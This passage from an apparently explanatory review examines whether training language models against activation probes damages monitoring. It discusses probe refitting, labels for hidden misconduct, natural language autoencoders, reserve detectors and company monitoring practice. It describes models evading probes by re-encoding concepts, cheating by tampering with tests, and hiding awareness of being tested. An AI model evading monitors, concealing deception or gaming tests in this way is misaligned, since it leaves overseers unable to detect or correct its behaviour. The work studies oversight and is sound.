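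Critics reply that training on activations as well as answers leaves the developer with no further way to check for hidden misconduct. If training on answers teaches a model to hide its misconduct, the developer can still read the model's reasoning, and if that becomes misleading, the developer can still examine the activations. These critics want interpretability to serve as a held-out test, used only to measure the result of training.

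Nanda also argued that the pressure on a detector depends on what else would satisfy the training objective. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so a detector only has to be harder to evade than the honest solution is to learn. The experiments with probe rewards fit this account fairly well. On Countdown, an honest strategy was easy to find, and the model soon stopped opening the forbidden file. The coding problems were harder to solve honestly, and most models kept cheating. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of difficulty.

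### Whether a new probe can take over

In February 2026, Nanda listed two open questions: whether a developer could fit a working probe to a model trained against a frozen probe, and how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it. The later experiments on harmful answers gave encouraging results on both.

Nanda was more worried about refitting probes repeatedly during training. A model can evade a frozen probe by moving the concept elsewhere, but refitting the probe to follow the concept puts pressure on the model to hide it from all probes. Frequently refitting an eraser did push a small network towards a nonlinear code, but language models have not shown this effect so far. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* offers its results with updated probes as evidence against a categorical ban, but agrees with Nanda that the risks need more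 research. Its runs lasted at most 50 steps, and Libon and colleagues leave open the effect of stronger optimisation.

These results depend on the developer having labelled examples to fit the new probe. The experiments all had them:

| Experiment | Concept | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libon and colleagues | Harmful answers | A dataset of labelled answers |
| Libon and colleagues | Dishonesty | Instructions telling a model to lie or be honest |
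| Wehner and Fritz | Toxicity | A text classifier |
| Prasad and colleagues | False claims | A language model with web search |
| Cundy and Gleave | Lies | Facts stated in the prompt |
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Opening a forbidden file | The model's actions |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Tampering with tests | The submitted code |

In every row, someone could determine the label without looking at the activations, so the probe was never the only way to catch the misconduct. Experimenters need such labels to know whether training worked.

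*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* suggests that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning at building a classifier when representative labelled data is available. Interpretability may help more where developers can't collect such data or judge behaviour directly. If so, most tests of whether probes can be replaced have been done in the settings where losing a probe matters least.

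### Labels for misconduct that nobody can see

Some labels depend only on the text. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whichever model processes them, so Libon and colleagues could run the same labelled answers through each new version of their model and refit the probe. Whether a statement is a lie also depends on the model. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a lie only if the model that writes it represents some other city as the capital. Training can change what a model represents as true, which would make an old label wrong for the same text.

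When a model processes a false sentence that someone else wrote, its activations may encode that the sentence is false without encoding any intention to deceive. A probe refitted on stored sentences of this kind could score well on held-out examples of the same type and still miss deception in the model's own answers. In the honesty experiment, new probes that were nearly perfect on instructed lies did much worse on lies told under pressure, which gives some reason for concern.

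Rare misconduct is hard to label even when people can recognise it. If it occurs in one answer in 10,000 and a new probe needs 100 examples, reviewers would have to read about a million answers. They could use the old probe to narrow the search. If it flags 1% of those answers and still catches half of the misconduct, they would find about 50 examples by reading 10,000 answers. But these would all be cases the old probe can still detect, so a new probe fitted to them might also miss the others.

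Developers can sometimes collect examples of misconduct by first training without a monitor, as Wong and colleagues did to collect hacks for their in-domain probe. They also used some of these hacks to set the threshold for the language-model judge, which was otherwise difficult to calibrate. This worked because tampering with tests is visible in the code. An unmonitored run would not provide labels for a model that deliberately performed badly and left no sign of it in its answers.

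Without labels, a developer cannot refit the probe or tell whether a falling probe score reflects better behaviour. Oversight then depends on the original probe, the one that training damages most. The argument for keeping probes out of training is therefore strongest for hidden misconduct, though the training experiments provide the least direct evidence about that case.

**Reading activations without labels.** One possible way around the problem is a detector that researchers can train on unlabelled text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe such a method, developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the language model under study:

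1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in words.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

The description has to contain enough information for the second copy to reconstruct the activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the method, describes the early explanations as uninformative and the early reconstructions as far off. Both improved with training, though nobody had given the system the meanings of the activations.

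During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The team checked these findings with other methods. The team also gave the method to AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

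If training changes how a model represents a concept, a developer could train a new autoencoder on the changed model and search the descriptions it produces for suspicious cases. This could weaken the premise that a developer can't replace a damaged detector. But the autoencoder's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description could include a false detail without hurting the reconstruction, so suspicious cases would need independent evidence before being used as labels. The method would also need testing on models trained against a probe, because descriptions that are useful on an ordinary model might leave out what an adapted model encodes in an unusual way.

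### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

People who want to train on activations hope to teach models something that cannot be specified through outputs. Libon and colleagues point out that training on outputs rewards answers that look aligned, which a model might learn to produce only during training. Nanda gives the similar reason that activations might show whether a model acted well for the right reasons or only because it was being watched. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that detectors that remain reliable under adversarial pressure could help make models aligned as well as detect when they are not.

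Probes can also make efficient use of labels, a smaller but better-tested gain. Libon and colleagues compared probe training with DPO on Mistral 7B, using the same paired answers for both. Probe training gave a better trade-off between harmlessness and general ability when data was limited, and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs. This comparison concerns harmful text, which people can already label, so it provides little evidence about the larger hope of training on a model's reasons.

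The loss depends on how well the detector worked and how much of the misconduct training removes. Let $s$ be the share of misconduct the detector catches before training, $s'$ the share it catches afterwards, and $r$ the share of misconduct that training eliminates. Training against the detector reduces the amount of undetected misconduct only if

$$(1-r)(1-s') < 1-s.$$

If training against a detector lowers its catch rate from 95% to 50%, the training has to eliminate more than 90% of the misconduct to reduce the amount that goes undetected. If the rate falls from 60% to 30%, eliminating about 43% is enough. If the developer can restore the original catch rate by refitting the detector, any reduction in misconduct also reduces the undetected amount.

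The formula assumes that catching misconduct solves the problem, for example because the developer blocks the answer or withholds the model. If the developer would release the model anyway, training that removes some misconduct may be more useful than detection that nobody acts on. Nanda also questioned whether interpretability had yet proved useful as a test, which corresponds to a low $s$ in the formula. Measuring $r$ or $s'$ requires knowing which answers are bad, so a developer would have to guess both for hidden misconduct.

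Part of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Critics fear that companies will use any helpful technique until someone shows that it causes concealment. Nanda replies that discouraging the research would also prevent people from finding out whether it does. These positions are compatible if researchers test the technique on small models while companies keep it out of their most capable ones.

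### Keeping some detectors in reserve

A compromise is to train against some detectors and keep others for testing. Cundy and Gleave recommended a separate lie detector for this purpose. However, it is hard to choose a test detector that doesn't fail along with the one used in training.

Two linear probes fitted to similar examples may have nearly parallel weights. Suppose each weight vector has length one and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. If training moves the activations of harmful answers a distance of 2 directly against the first probe's weights, the first probe's scores for those answers fall by 2 and the second probe's fall by 1.8, even though the second probe was not used in training. The scores of a probe with weights perpendicular to the first probe's would not change.

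Holding out a probe at a layer far from the monitored one may help when the probe is used as a reward, because drift in the coding experiments was concentrated around the monitored layer. But training with gradients through a probe damaged the original probes at most layers, so a reserve probe at another layer would have offered little protection. Text judges are not reliably independent of each other either, since several lost accuracy on the same answers after training against only one of them.

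Even using a detector purely as a test puts some selection pressure on it. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model and a test catches 90% of these without ever rejecting an honest model. A developer who discards failures and starts again until a model passes will end up with a deceptive model in about 2.4% of cases:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.024.$$

Testing models with a probe and rejecting those that fail is very useful, but any deceptive model that remains has already passed, so repeating the same test may not catch it. Training against a probe can adapt a model to it over thousands of small updates, while rejecting models that fail selects far less strongly for models that evade the probe. That selection still gets stronger if developers keep adjusting their training until a model passes.

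*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* instead proposes letting a company train on interpretability once but not repeatedly. The company would have to run its evaluations on the version from before that training and make that version as widely available as the new one. The restriction is meant to guard against a form of natural selection. If developers alternate between training for new capabilities and removing whatever misconduct their detectors find, the misconduct that survives each round will be harder to find.

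If developers keep the earlier version, they have a model on which the detectors haven't been compromised. They can test it for misconduct that existed before the intervention, but those tests can't establish how the new version behaves and would miss any problem that the final training stage introduced.

### What training is allowed to change

Byrnes suggests judging each method by whether the reward can alter the representation the detector reads. Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that straightforwardly training language models on interpretability signals is almost certainly a very bad idea, but doesn't think this rules out such training for every learning system.

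The motivating example is human compassion. A person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must connect beliefs about the friend to a reward signal. Byrnes proposes that this connection survives because the brain uses rewards to update desires, but updates beliefs mainly by whether predictions come true. The reward therefore doesn't directly push the person to believe that the friend is fine.

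A language model lacks this separation, because the same weights affect both the activations that a probe reads and the text that is rewarded. Passing gradients through the probe's score leads to the failure Byrnes wants to avoid. Using the score only as a reward removes this direct gradient path, and computing it from a frozen copy of the model comes closer still to the separation Byrnes describes.

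Even with a perfect separation, training could still favor deception that the detector misses. Suppose a system could already carry out two deceptive plans, and only one triggers the detector. If the system happened to try the other, rewarding low detector scores would make that plan more common, even though the reward didn't create it. Byrnes added this qualification after publishing the essay. It matches the coding runs, where hacking first spread through cases that the probe already misclassified.

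Readers of the essay suggested other ways to restrict what training can change. One was to update only the parameters responsible for desires, though it is unclear whether a language model has such parameters. Another was to recompute the probe at every step and let the gradient flow through its construction, with a loss that rewards the probe's accuracy. Moving the concept to a new linear direction would then not evade the probe, because the recomputed probe would find it there. The reader who proposed this acknowledged that a nonlinear encoding could still evade the probe.

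A third suggestion is to change the model's prompt instead of its weights. An automated process revises the prompt until the model performs well, and people then read the result to see what instructions the process has produced. They can accept the prompt, edit it or start again. What they find is not used as a penalty in the automated process, so the process does not directly favor prompts that hide things from them. The method depends on the prompt staying in language that people understand as well as the model does.

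### Current practice

AI companies already use activations for monitoring, partly because other evidence is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes working activation monitors more valuable, so damaging them would do more harm.

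Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its work towards catching and explaining misbehaviour in current models. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. Activation probes form the lowest layer. The layers above are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to incidents. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also treats it as a separate problem to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to conceal or evade.

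Using several detectors offers some protection if one fails, provided that they don't share the same blind spots. Libon and colleagues note that inputs optimised against activation-based defences have got past them. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.
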